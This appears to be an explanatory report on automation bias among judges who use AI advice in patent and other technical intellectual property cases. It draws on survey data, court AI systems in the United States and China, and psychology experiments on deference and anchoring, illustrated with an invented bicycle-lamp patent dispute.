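# Automation bias among judges using AI advice in patent and other technical intellectual property cases

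## What technical IP cases ask of judges and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, instead of checking it oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, but it now concerns courts too, because judges can ask an artificial intelligence (AI) system a question and get a finished answer. It is an obvious concern in patent cases and other technical intellectual property (IP) disputes, where a judge trained in law may have to decide how a battery or a radio protocol works and may have little means of telling a good answer from a bad one. No published study appears to have tested how judges use AI recommendations in patent cases. The available evidence comes from judges in other kinds of cases, people who do patent work but are not judges, and people who are neither.

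### A patent claim and the questions it raises

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention for a limited period. The document ends with one or more numbered sentences, called claims, which mark the boundary of that right. Suppose that a company owns a patent with this (invented) claim:

> A bicycle lamp comprising a light source, a battery, and a sensor that switches the light source on when it becomes dark.

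A competitor sells a lamp that has no light detector. It uses a satellite positioning chip and a clock to calculate when the sun sets at the rider's location, and switches on then. The patent owner sues.

The court must first decide what the claim means. "Sensor" might cover only a component that responds to light, or any component that determines that it is dark. Choosing between these readings is called claim construction. In the United States, this is the judge's job even when a jury decides the rest. Under the Northern District of California's *Model Patent Jury Instructions* (2017), which a committee of judges and lawyers drafted, jurors must accept the judge's interpretation as correct.

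The next question is infringement, which means whether the accused product falls within the claim. The competitor's lamp has no sensor under the narrow reading, so it falls within the claim's wording only under the broad one. The patent owner has to show that infringement is more likely than not.

The competitor will also argue that the claim is invalid, meaning that the patent office should not have granted it. Validity depends on the prior art, which is what was publicly known before the patent's relevant date. An examiner has already searched the prior art but may have missed something. Suppose the competitor finds an old catalogue that describes a battery-powered bicycle lamp with a clock that turns it on at dusk. If "sensor" has the broad meaning, the catalogue lamp has every element of the claim, so the claim is not new. If it has the narrow meaning, the catalogue lamp does not invalidate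 the claim, but the claim no longer covers the competitor's product. The meaning of one word therefore settles most of the case, and a mistake about it would affect every decision that follows.

A claim must be non-obvious as well as new. Even if the claim is read narrowly and nobody had ever put a light sensor on a bicycle lamp, it is invalid if the combination would have been obvious to the skilled person, a hypothetical practitioner of ordinary skill in the field. (European law asks whether there is an inventive step.) Bicycle lamps with hand switches and garden lamps with light sensors were both already common. The skilled person here might be a competent designer of small battery-powered lights, with a few years' experience but no great inventiveness. Courts also use this person's understanding to interpret the claim. According to a guide published by Legal 500, they generally give its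 terms the plain and ordinary meaning that such a person would have understood at the time of the invention.

American courts break obviousness into four factors. The American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Model Patent Jury Instructions* list them as the scope and content of the prior art, the differences between the prior art and the claimed invention, the level of ordinary skill, and "other considerations", which the Western District of Pennsylvania (2015) more informatively calls objective evidence of non-obviousness. A typical example of such evidence is commercial success. For the lamp, the first two factors are easy enough. The prior art includes hand-switched bicycle lamps and garden lamps with sensors, but no bicycle lamp with a sensor. A judge needs help with the third factor. The headlights of a passing car would trigger a light sensor and switch the lamp off just when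 the cyclist most needs to be seen. The step looks obvious if an ordinary designer knew a simple remedy, such as a short delay, but not if designers at the time saw the glare as a reason to keep light sensors off vehicles altogether. The judge must answer as of a past date, from the standpoint of someone with training the judge may lack, and after reading a patent that discloses the solution.

### Who decides

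In the United States, patent owners normally sue in a federal district court, whose judges hear everything from criminal trials to commercial disputes. Relatively few of these judges have a scientific or technical background, according to *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges*, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Either side may demand a jury, and since the mid-1990s juries have heard about 70 percent of the patent cases that went to trial. Jurors rarely have technical training either.

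These judges get help mostly from interested parties. *Judging Patents* (Kumar, 2021) describes a system in which experts hired by each side explain the technology and the judge sifts through their differing accounts. Some judges hire law clerks with science degrees. A court can also appoint its own expert, or a special master who gives an initial decision on a matter such as claim construction, though few courts do. Experience of patent law is more common than technical knowledge. By Kumar's figures, 61 percent of new patent cases went to five district courts, so some trial judges see many patents without having studied any of the underlying science.

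Appeals in patent cases go to a single specialised court, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which Congress created in 1982. Kumar counted five judges with science-related degrees among its twelve. The court assigns cases to panels at random, so a judge with a chemistry degree may well hear a software case.

The most technically trained decision-makers in the American system sit outside the courts, on the patent office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board. *United States of America*, Menell and Schmitt's chapter in the WIPO guide, reports that the board has about 200 administrative patent judges, who have both legal and scientific or engineering training and hear contested cases in panels of three. In the board's main procedure, inter partes review, a challenger asks it to cancel claims as not new or as obvious, relying only on earlier patents and printed publications. The challenger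 must prove invalidity by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), whereas an accused infringer in district court must show that invalidity is highly probable. The board could therefore cancel the lamp claim on evidence that would not have been enough at trial.

Several European countries appoint judges with technical training to hear patent cases. In Germany, panels of legally and technically qualified judges hear actions to invalidate a patent. The technical judges have science or engineering backgrounds and, as Kumar explains, sit only in cases within their own technical field. Switzerland relies mainly on part-time technical judges who also practise as patent attorneys and join a panel case by case. Danish patent cases have two technical judges and one legal judge. The Unified Patent Court, still a proposal when Kumar wrote, opened in 2023 and extends the use of technically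 qualified judges across much of the European Union.

Chinese courts may appoint a technical investigation officer, who has technical training, takes part in the proceedings and gives an opinion on the technical facts. WIPO classes these officers as support staff, not adjudicators, and the judge still decides the case. China introduced the system at the end of 2014, when it was setting up intellectual property courts in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and the Supreme People's Court issued fuller rules in 2019.

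WIPO notes in comparing jurisdictions that how much a court relies on expert evidence varies with the judge's own expertise. If an AI answer about the bicycle lamp confused a light sensor with a timer, a panel that included an electrical engineer might notice at once, while a generalist judge would probably depend on the losing party's expert to point it out. Whether technically trained judges actually defer less to AI advice is an empirical question that their qualifications alone cannot settle.

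### Technical disputes beyond patents

Besides patent cases, the Chinese rules of 2019 allow an investigation officer in cases about computer software, technical secrets, new plant varieties and the layout designs of integrated circuits. In a software copyright case, the court may have to compare two large bodies of source code. A program can count the matching lines in seconds, but the count does not separate copied expression from standard routines that both sides took from the same library. A trade secret case may depend on whether a rival's manufacturing process uses a particular temperature sequence, and whether engineers in the industry already knew it.

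Trade mark disputes seldom need an engineer, but this report includes them because software can easily compare the words and images in dispute. The legal question is usually whether consumers would be confused about where the goods come from, which depends on the goods, the buyers and the way they shop as well as on the shapes of the logos. A similarity score of 87 percent between two logos addresses only part of that question, even though it looks like an answer. WIPO's *Judicial Administration Structure for IP Disputes* shows that in the United States, unlike patent appeals, trade mark and copyright appeals from the district courts go to the regional appeal courts and not to the Federal Circuit.

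### Automation bias and its two errors

The European Union's AI Act recently gave automation bias a legal definition. Article 14, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this wording legally expedient but scientifically simplified. They point out that psychologists treat the bias mainly as a problem of misplaced attention, and had documented it long before large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can answer questions and draft documents. People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, even when the machine has proved more accurate.

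*Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, distinguishes two errors that automation bias can produce. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, either without checking it against other available information or despite that information. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it.

Suppose the judge in the lamp case asks an AI system whether the claim was obvious, and it answers that an earlier garden-lamp patent describes a delay that stops passing headlights from switching the lamp off. The garden-lamp patent contains no such passage. It is only four pages long and is in the court file, but the judge makes a commission error by adopting the answer without opening it and revoking the patent in dispute. The judge could make an omission error by asking the system to summarise three hundred exhibits and list any that bear on validity,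 then assuming the list is complete. If the system leaves out exhibit 212, a Japanese application that shows a light sensor on a bicycle lamp, the claim survives. Omission errors are probably harder to notice afterwards, since a judgment that never mentions exhibit 212 contains no false sentence to correct.

Skitka's first experiment suggests how common such errors can be, though her participants were 80 undergraduates using a flight simulator, not judges or patent specialists. The students responded to 100 events on their instruments. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, and they knew that the aid was fallible while the instruments were always right. At six events the aid stayed silent, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students without it. At six other events the aid's recommendation contradicted the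 instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Overrating the aid does not seem to explain these errors, because the students afterwards rated its directives as about 82 percent accurate, when the true figure was 94 percent.

Experience reduced automation bias in one study of radiologists but did not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly dropped from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Inexperienced readers fell much further, to 19.8 percent. Radiologists judge material in their own field, while a generalist judge reading a circuit diagram does not. But a judge also has more time, hears from two opposing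 parties and must give reasons, so it is not clear whether judges would be more or less susceptible than radiologists.

### When deference is warranted

Deference means giving weight to a recommendation because of its source. It is not in itself a bias, since it can improve overall performance. In Skitka's study, students with the flawed aid averaged 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gained more on the events where the aid was right than they lost where it was silent or wrong, so telling them to ignore it would have made them worse at the task as a whole.

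The same reasoning applies to a court. Suppose a judge working alone would read a circuit diagram correctly six times in ten, and a technical adviser nine times in ten. A judge who follows the adviser will make fewer mistakes but will still be wrong one time in ten, and those mistakes are not evidence of bias. Patent law could hardly work without this kind of deference, because the judge has to reason as the skilled person would, and someone has to tell the judge what that person knew.

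Deference becomes unwarranted when the weight outruns the reliability. An AI system might have an excellent record at describing circuits and no record at all on what lamp designers would have found obvious in 2009; to trust it on the second question because of the first is a mistake. So is trusting it on the first after the patent owner's expert has named the page that contradicts it, if the judge does not turn to the page. In both cases the fault lies in how the judge used the advice, and it would be a fault even if the advice happened to be correct. (Someone may also object that a judge should not hand a decision to a machine however accurate the machine is. That is an objection about who has the authority to decide, and it needs a separate argument.)

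Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests that the cause is too much trust, when several mechanisms can produce the same error and training people to trust less will not address all of them. The judge who missed exhibit 212, for example, may have had little faith in the summary but no time to read three hundred exhibits.

Both errors also presuppose a right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that legal proceedings have no ground truth independent of the procedure, so the only test of one court's decision is another court's decision. Kumar cites a 2001 study by Kimberly Moore that put the reversal rate for district courts' claim constructions at 33 percent. That figure measures how often appeal judges disagreed with trial judges, though Moore read it as a sign that trial judges were not accurate enough. Laux and Ruschemeier's argument seems right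 for a conclusion such as "obvious". It is less persuasive for the smaller questions that lead up to the conclusion, many of which have answers outside any courtroom, such as whether the garden-lamp patent describes a delay or when the catalogue was published. If a court gets one of those wrong after consulting an AI system, anyone can demonstrate the error, but it would take more to show that automation bias caused it. As Laux and Ruschemeier say, a single decision will rarely be enough.

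## Tracing how AI advice reaches the judge

AI output can enter a patent case at several points. The judge or a law clerk may ask a commercial tool a question or use the court's own system. A party may file AI output as evidence or argument, and its expert may use AI to prepare a report. The patent office may have run an AI search years earlier, when deciding whether to grant the patent. Sometimes neither the judge nor the parties will know that AI was used.

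The output also comes in different forms. A recommendation proposes an answer, such as that the lamp claim is obvious. A summary condenses material the judge would otherwise have to read, and a draft supplies wording for the decision. A wrong recommendation can lead to a commission error, and an incomplete summary can lead to an omission error. A draft can lead to both, because it contains a conclusion and may leave out the evidence against it.

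### Tools that judges and clerks choose

The best figures on this route come from the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) listed 1,738 active federal judges and drew a random sample of about 29 percent from each of four groups: bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. In December 2025 they emailed a five-minute survey to the 502 judges in the sample, and 112 (22.3 percent) replied. The response rate was 33.7 percent among bankruptcy judges, 23.6 percent among district judges and 18.1 percent among magistrate judges. Six appeals judges (11.8 percent) replied, too few to represent their colleagues.

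More than 60 percent of the respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so daily or weekly. Northwestern University's announcement, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), includes in the 60 percent figure the 19.6 percent of judges who used the tools "rarely". Without them, the figure is 42 percent. Judges most often used the AI research features of Westlaw, a legal database (38.4 percent), followed by ChatGPT (28.6 percent). District judges, who try patent cases, used AI less than the group as a whole, and 46.5 percent of them never used it at work.

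Of the 110 judges who answered the survey's question about tasks, 30.0 percent used AI for legal research and 15.5 percent for reviewing documents. Only 4.5 percent (five judges) used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8 percent (two judges) to "make decisions". Another 1.8 percent used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders. These low figures are weak evidence that AI seldom affects rulings, because a judge who asks a research tool whether an argument is sound and then adopts the answer might well tick only "legal research". Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, saying they did not use AI in their work after reporting earlier in the survey that they used one of the listed tools.

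Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points for the whole sample. That allows for chance but not for the possibility that AI users were more or less willing to reply. The survey also did not ask about patent cases. Since five district courts received most new patent suits in Kumar's figures, the 43 district judges who replied may include few who hear such cases regularly. One comment describes something close to the situation of a generalist judge with a patent case. The respondent wrote that chambers used AI mostly as a starting point for background research on unfamiliar areas of law or underlying facts, including technology.

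The kind of AI output a judge sees depends on what the judge asks for. *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and co-author of the survey, uploads the filings in a case and gets back a summary in the form of a timeline of events and claims. He may also ask for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument, and in areas he knows well he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has decided. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida state court, asks for an analysis of the law in the parties' pleadings. The response states whether a point is good law, so it is a recommendation even though it is presented as research.

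Much of judges' AI use may be administrative. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts report on early adopters, who found AI most helpful for tasks such as planning educational events and drafting speeches. All of these judges used generative AI, so the report cannot show how common AI use is among judges generally.

The parties normally see the judge's question and the tool's answer only if a disclosure rule requires it. Otherwise, they can catch only the mistakes that show up in the ruling. Wu recounts that in 2025 lawyers alerted two federal judges to nonexistent cases in their rulings, which the judges attributed to a clerk and an intern using AI. Lawyers can catch that kind of error by looking up the cases. But if an AI explanation led a judge to misunderstand the lamp's circuit, the parties would probably see an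 ordinary-looking technical mistake and have no reason to suspect that AI caused it.

Even the judge may not know whether advice came from AI. Respondents more often reported AI use for legal research by others in their chambers (39.8 percent) than by themselves, and some said they did not know what their clerks did. About one judge in five formally prohibited AI in chambers, and about one in four had no official policy. Suppose a clerk asks a chatbot what a lamp designer would have known in 2009 and puts the answer in a memo. A judge who follows the memo is deferring to the clerk. Any automation bias would have occurred when the clerk relied on the chatbot, so a study that observed only the judge would miss it.

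### Systems that courts supply

A court can choose one AI system for all its judges, which at least makes it possible to find out what they use. The Los Angeles County Superior Court, a state court, announced a one-year pilot in March 2026 with Learned Hand, a start-up that makes an AI tool for judges. Wu reports that the court allows the tool only on certain civil motions. Samantha Jessner, a judge who is testing it, asks it for the controlling California authorities on a subject. She also uses AI to help draft rulings, but says she decides first. The company says trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its product.

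The Los Angeles pilot does not cover patent infringement suits because only federal courts can hear them. A California state court could hear a trade secret dispute about a manufacturing process, but Wu mentions no IP case among the pilot's uses.

The courts of Shenzhen, a technology centre in southern China, use AI for much more of a judge's work. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* describes a system, launched in June 2024, that covers case filing, document review, hearings and drafting. It analyses the facts, identifies the key issues, retrieves similar judgments and generates reasoning for the judgment, so the judge gets a summary, a recommendation and a draft from the same system. During hearings, the system records what each side says and flags points that need clarification. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, said that in one case it found inconsistencies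 between loan agreements and interest rates, which prompted her to ask about them in court.

The parties in that case could hear Fu's questions and answer them, but Newsgd does not say whether they could read the system's analysis or draft reasoning. Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, says that judges review and modify the generated documents and that the process is traceable, but a record that supervisors can trace helps the losing party only if that party can see it.

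Newsgd reports that courts used the system in 95 percent of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases. Those cases may include IP disputes, but no published account of the system, including Newsgd's, identifies one or describes it answering a technical question in a patent case.

### What Shenzhen's caseload figures measure

Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the Guangdong average. Zheng, in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, took these figures from the court's own social media post. They imply an average of 495 cases in 2024 and an increase of about 50 percent. Newsgd reported about 700,000 cases a year for 1,173 judges, or nearly 600 each. If that was the 2024 average, the increase was closer to 25 percent. The two sets of figures may be based on different counts of cases or judges.

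Neither version shows whether judges defer to the system. A judge could reach 744 cases by reading each file in full, deciding the case and letting the system type up the result, or by signing whatever reasoning the system produced.

The time saved on paperwork alone might explain the increase. Newsgd reports that the system cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes. Suppose a judge closes 495 cases in a working year of 1,800 hours, or about 3.6 hours per case. If each case needs two documents and the judge saves 55 minutes on each, the time per case falls to 1.8 hours. The judge could then close about 1,000 cases a year without giving less thought to any of them. But the same increase could also come from judges who stopped checking drafts. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how often judges changed the drafts, and especially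 what they did when a draft was wrong.

### The Supreme People's Court's model

In November 2024, China's Supreme People's Court introduced its own LLM, Faxin. Sprick reports in *AI for China's Courts* that a laboratory at Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest developed it, and a division of the court's publishing house managed the project. The training data come from four legal databases. One holds almost 160 million court decisions. The others contain selected cases, laws and academic writing, and guidance for court staff on applying the law.

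These sources should help a model find what courts have decided about obviousness. They are less likely to show what a lamp designer knew in 2009, although the general-purpose model underlying Faxin may have learned some engineering elsewhere. Sprick says it is unclear how the court tested Faxin. On LawBench, a set of legal tests, other Chinese legal models did well at predicting criminal sentences but much worse at citing specific articles of law or applying them accurately. Faxin's results on those tests are not available, and even good results would not show that it could read a circuit diagram.

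It is also hard to tell how much courts use Faxin in their daily work. The University of Oxford's *China*, an overview of AI in Chinese criminal justice, says that Shenzhen's system is built on the Supreme People's Court's model, but it does not call that model Faxin. Shenzhen's system went into use five months before Faxin's launch, so it may have started with an earlier model. Sprick cites an official 2023 report that 98 percent of Chinese courts used generative AI and more than 97 percent used systems that automatically suggest similar cases. Those percentages count courts with access to a tool and don't measure how many judges follow its advice.

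Chinese policy leaves the decision to the judge. The Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI should never replace a judge, however advanced the technology, and its president, Zhang Jun, again limited AI to an assisting role in his March 2026 work report, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). Under this policy, a judge can still adopt an AI draft that is wrong.

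### Where courts use AI in IP cases

The one court-supplied AI tool with clearly documented use in IP cases compares textile patterns for copyright disputes. The Keqiao District People's Court in Shaoxing, an eastern Chinese city with a large textile industry, introduced it in 2021. China Daily's *Shaoxing's AI-driven copyright review system adopted nationwide* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the court opened it to 560 courts with IP jurisdiction. The tool searches for duplicates of a pattern, provides material for judging the pattern's originality, and analyses possible infringement. The first two functions give the judge something to compare, while the third comes closer to a recommendation on the legal question.

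An early case shows how the result can reach the parties. A plaintiff claimed to own the pattern on a shirt and sued several merchants in the city of Yiwu for selling it. The Yiwu court asked the Keqiao court to trace the pattern, and the search found that a Japanese company had made the shirt before the date the plaintiff claimed. *图案侵权如何认定？* ("How is pattern infringement determined?"; 张 and 徐, 2021) reports that the judge immediately told the plaintiff, who then asked to withdraw the case. The plaintiff could have disputed the search, since both sides can investigate the age of a shirt, but after the withdrawal no court had to decide whether the search was right.

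The same article says that courts had used the tool in 155 cases, and that it had identified 82 instances of infringement and was 99 percent accurate. It does not say who checked those results or how. The tool can find only works in its database, which held more than 300,000 registered works in 2021 according to 张 and 徐, but about 103,000 according to Newsgd's later account. A judge who took an empty result as proof of originality would risk an omission error. Zhang Qin, a judge quoted by Newsgd, said that AI's objectivity gave rulings a more reliable foundation. That would be a reason for confidence if independent tests had confirmed the tool's accuracy, since a machine can be consistent and still be wrong. China Daily reported that pattern infringement cases in the city fell by more than 90 percent, but this does not show that the tool is accurate, because fewer lawsuits could mean less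 copying or fewer owners willing to sue.

The public record on patents is much thinner. Cao (2025) reports in *Beijing IP court's move to appoint technicians as investigators pays off* that the Beijing Intellectual Property Court has appointed 306 technical investigation officers, who helped with more than 4,500 cases in the decade to 2025. These officers are human, and no public account appears to describe an AI system that answers technical questions for the court's judges. There also appears to be no public account of judges at the Unified Patent Court or in Germany's patent courts using AI to decide whether a patent is valid or infringed. Individual judges there may consult commercial tools without announcing it, as many American judges do.

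### AI output that a party files

A party can put AI output directly before the court. In the lamp case, the competitor might file an LLM-generated table that sets each element of the claim beside a passage from the old catalogue. The table amounts to a recommendation to find that the catalogue contains everything in the claim. The patent owner gets a copy and can point out errors, such as that the passage beside "sensor" describes a clock. The judge lacks this safeguard when consulting a chatbot in private. European Patent Office appeal boards have already ruled on chatbot answers that parties filed as evidence.

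A party may also have used AI to write its brief without disclosing it. Some courts now require disclosure, but elsewhere the judge sees only a legal argument signed by a lawyer. The other side can check the brief if it has the time and money. One judge in Jaitley and colleagues' survey, whose caseload had averaged 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, admitted being unlikely to spot invented cases and quotations unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out.

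A judge might then use AI to summarise a brief that AI wrote. If the brief includes the false statement that the garden-lamp patent describes a delay, an accurate summary will repeat it. The judge may take the summary as independent support for the statement, though the tool did not use the patent to produce it.

### AI behind an expert's report

AI advice is harder to trace in an expert's report. Suppose the competitor's engineer asks an LLM to search the lamp's control software, finds the part that calculates sunset, and explains in a signed report that the product has no sensor. The judge sees a qualified person's opinion, supported by extracts from the code. The LLM may have recommended a conclusion about infringement or only listed files to read, and the engineer may not state which in the report. American procedure requires experts to disclose the facts and data they considered, and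 the opposing lawyer can question them about their methods but has to know what to ask.

Sometimes AI tools cannot be used on the technical evidence at all. In December 2026, Texas federal judge Robert Schroeder refused to let Sectra Communications use them to analyse source code from Cisco Systems and Fortinet (Law360, 2026). Sectra had accused both companies of infringing a patent on switching mobile devices between Wi-Fi and cellular connections. The court's protective order, which governs how each side handles the other's confidential material, let the company producing the code approve any software used to review it. Cisco and Fortinet objected that an AI tool might escape its restricted environment and expose the code. Sectra replied that this was impossible because the review computers would not be connected to the internet.

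Schroeder found the objection reasonable. In his view, Sectra wanted the tools largely for convenience and to save money, which did not outweigh the risk of accidental disclosure. He based his order on confidentiality and the terms of one protective order. He did not find that AI analysis of code was inaccurate, and other courts may allow it on different terms. In these two cases, though, no AI analysis of the defendants' code should reach the judge through Sectra's experts.

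### AI search before the dispute

AI may have influenced a patent case before the lawsuit begins. In 2022, the United States Patent and Trademark Office added an AI similarity search to its examiners' software. The search takes a patent application and returns a list of similar documents, and the examiner decides which of them matter. In October 2025, the office began a pilot that sends participating applicants an automated list of up to ten documents before an examiner takes up the application. The European Patent Office also uses AI to help its examiners find and classify earlier documents. The users in these documented examples are examiners and applicants, not judges.

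The list is suggested reading, not a recommendation to grant or refuse the patent. A judge in a later case normally sees the granted patent and the earlier documents it cites. In the United States, the parties can also consult the examination file, which includes the examiner's search record. That record may show which searches the examiner ran but not why a particular document ranked too low for anyone to open it.

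Such an omission can affect a later court case. Suppose the search failed to list the Japanese application that shows a light sensor on a bicycle lamp, and the examiner granted the patent without seeing it. An American court would presume the patent valid and hold the competitor to the higher standard of proof. The judge would be applying the law correctly and might never have used AI, but the patent owner would still benefit from the examiner's reliance on an incomplete list. The competitor's best remedy would be to find the Japanese application and submit it as evidence.

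## Why a judge may accept a wrong recommendation

Several mental processes can lead a judge to accept a wrong AI answer, and they are easiest to tell apart on a single task. Suppose the judge in the lamp case has to decide whether a skilled designer would have combined an earlier patent on a hand-switched bicycle lamp with the garden-lamp patent. Together the two patents contain every element of the claim, but the skilled designer must also have had a reason to put the sensor on the bicycle lamp, not just the ability to do it.

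The patent owner's expert says that designers saw the glare of passing headlights as a reason to keep light sensors off vehicles. Suppose the expert is right and the combination was not obvious, but the judge receives an AI recommendation to find it obvious. The recommendation again includes the false claim that the garden-lamp patent solves the headlight problem with a short delay.

Judges took part in the main experiments on anchoring, but they were setting damages and fines. Most of the evidence on the other mechanisms comes from people outside the courts.

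### Saving effort

A judge may accept a wrong recommendation simply because checking it takes work. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of AI advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

In the lamp case, reading the two patents and the experts' reports might take an afternoon, while the AI system answers in a minute. The answer sounds plausible, and the judge expects that checking would only confirm it, so the judge never opens the garden-lamp patent. A judge can do this without having a high opinion of the system, if a small chance of finding a mistake does not seem worth an afternoon of reading. The students in Skitka's study followed their aid's wrong directives even though they underrated its accuracy.

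Even a little extra work can make people less likely to correct an AI system's errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) showed 2,784 participants tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and asked them to accept each value an AI system had extracted or flag it as wrong. Participants who also had to type in the right value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values than the others. Offering a bonus for high accuracy had no meaningful effect.

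Deciding what was obvious is much harder than checking a number against a table, but in both tasks rejecting the AI's answer takes more work than accepting it, and the difference is larger for the judge. A judge who rejects the answer has to work out what a lamp designer would have done about the headlights and then explain it, whereas a judge who accepts it can adopt reasons that are already written. Rejecting an answer takes more work as the technology gets harder, so technical difficulty should make judges more likely to accept wrong answers. This is an inference, because Beck and colleagues varied the work of correcting an error, not the difficulty of the material.

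### Crediting the machine with expertise

A judge can also read the contrary evidence and discount it. The patent owner's expert says that designers avoided light sensors on vehicles, but the AI system's advice is that they knew a remedy. The judge reasons that a system trained on a huge amount of engineering text is probably better informed than a single witness paid by one side. The judge has noticed the disagreement but settles it by comparing the sources instead of looking for the passage about the delay.

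An AI label can change how experts treat a mistake. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI system. The experts then revised the score, and the researchers measured the error that remained against an objective rating. When the original score was too harsh, the remaining error was 22 percent larger under the AI label. For example, if experts left an error of 10 marks under the human label, they would leave about 12 under the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

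According to Goulas and colleagues, over half of the effect in the harsh condition came from experts attributing more ability and responsibility to the algorithm. This supports the idea that people defer to a machine's supposed expertise, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers assigned the labels at random but only measured what the experts thought of the algorithm. It is also hard to say which condition the lamp case resembles, because a wrong finding of obviousness is harsh on the patent owner and generous to the competitor.

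The evidence is mixed on whether a good record increases this kind of trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues in which the first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Every radiologist saw the correct suggestions first, so the study cannot show whether they had any effect. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the AI's suggestions in the first three tables either all correct or all wrong, and found no meaningful effect on performance.

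Judges probably defer more to an AI's supposed expertise when a case is technically difficult, because a judge who knows little about circuits has less knowledge with which to question its advice. In the radiology study, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers more often than experienced ones, which is consistent with this. Applying that finding to judges in patent cases is still an inference.

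### Attention under workload

A judge who intends to check an AI's answer may still check it poorly because other work takes up their attention. Psychologists use the term "complacency" for insufficient monitoring of an automated system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, reports that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The review found it in both experts and novices, and practice alone did not overcome it.

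Suppose the judge has to rule on obviousness, infringement and damages in the same week, along with two criminal sentences. Only obviousness already has a tidy answer, so the judge leaves it until last. By the time the judge opens the garden-lamp patent, it is late, and the judge only wants to confirm that the delay is there. Page three describes a capacitor that smooths the power supply and responds slowly to changes in voltage. The judge mistakes this for the delay and moves on. A record of which documents the judge opened would still show that the judge had checked the patent.

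The comparison with aviation is limited because a judge can usually put a hard question aside for a day, while a pilot may have only seconds to divide between instruments. Technical difficulty could leave a judge less attention for checking each answer, because the whole case is more demanding. But a judge who knows that obviousness is the hard question may spend more time on it and less on other questions. No study of judges appears to have tested which effect is larger.

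Warning people about automation bias may help somewhat. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. However, *Check the box!*, an article on AI in personnel selection, describes a flight simulation in which participants who were warned about the bias and encouraged to verify did better than a control group.

### Anchoring on a first answer

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on later judgment, and it can affect even a judge who reads every document and distrusts the AI system. *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) describes a classic experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The average estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent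 among those who saw 65.

Judges are susceptible to anchoring too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges, who assist the district courts and try some civil cases, for anchoring and four other cognitive illusions. In the anchoring problem, the judges decided how much compensation to award an electrician who lost the use of his legs when a company's delivery truck hit him after its brakes failed. One group received only these facts. The other group first ruled on the company's request to dismiss the case because it did not meet the $75,000 minimum for a federal suit of that kind. The electrician's losses were plainly greater than that, and all but two of these judges rejected the request.

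The $75,000 figure lowered the judges' awards even though, by denying the request, they had accepted that it was far too low for this man's injuries. The 66 judges who had not seen the request awarded an average of $1,249,000, and the 50 who had seen it awarded an average of $882,000, about 29 percent less.

In a later experiment, some judges learned that an injured teacher's lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks, which a judge may not take into account at trial. These judges awarded $2,210,000 on average, compared with $808,000 from judges who had heard no figure. The medians were much closer, at $1 million and $700,000, so a few very large awards probably explain part of the gap between the averages.

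Even a meaningless number can act as an anchor. *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, the researchers' summary on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a case they gave to 526 judges about a bar that had broken a noise ordinance. Half the judges read that the bar was called Roadhouse 58, after its street address, and the other half read that it was called Roadhouse 11,866. The median fine was $1,000 for Roadhouse 58 and $1,683 for Roadhouse 11,866, and seven judges set the fine for Roadhouse 11,866 at exactly $11,866.

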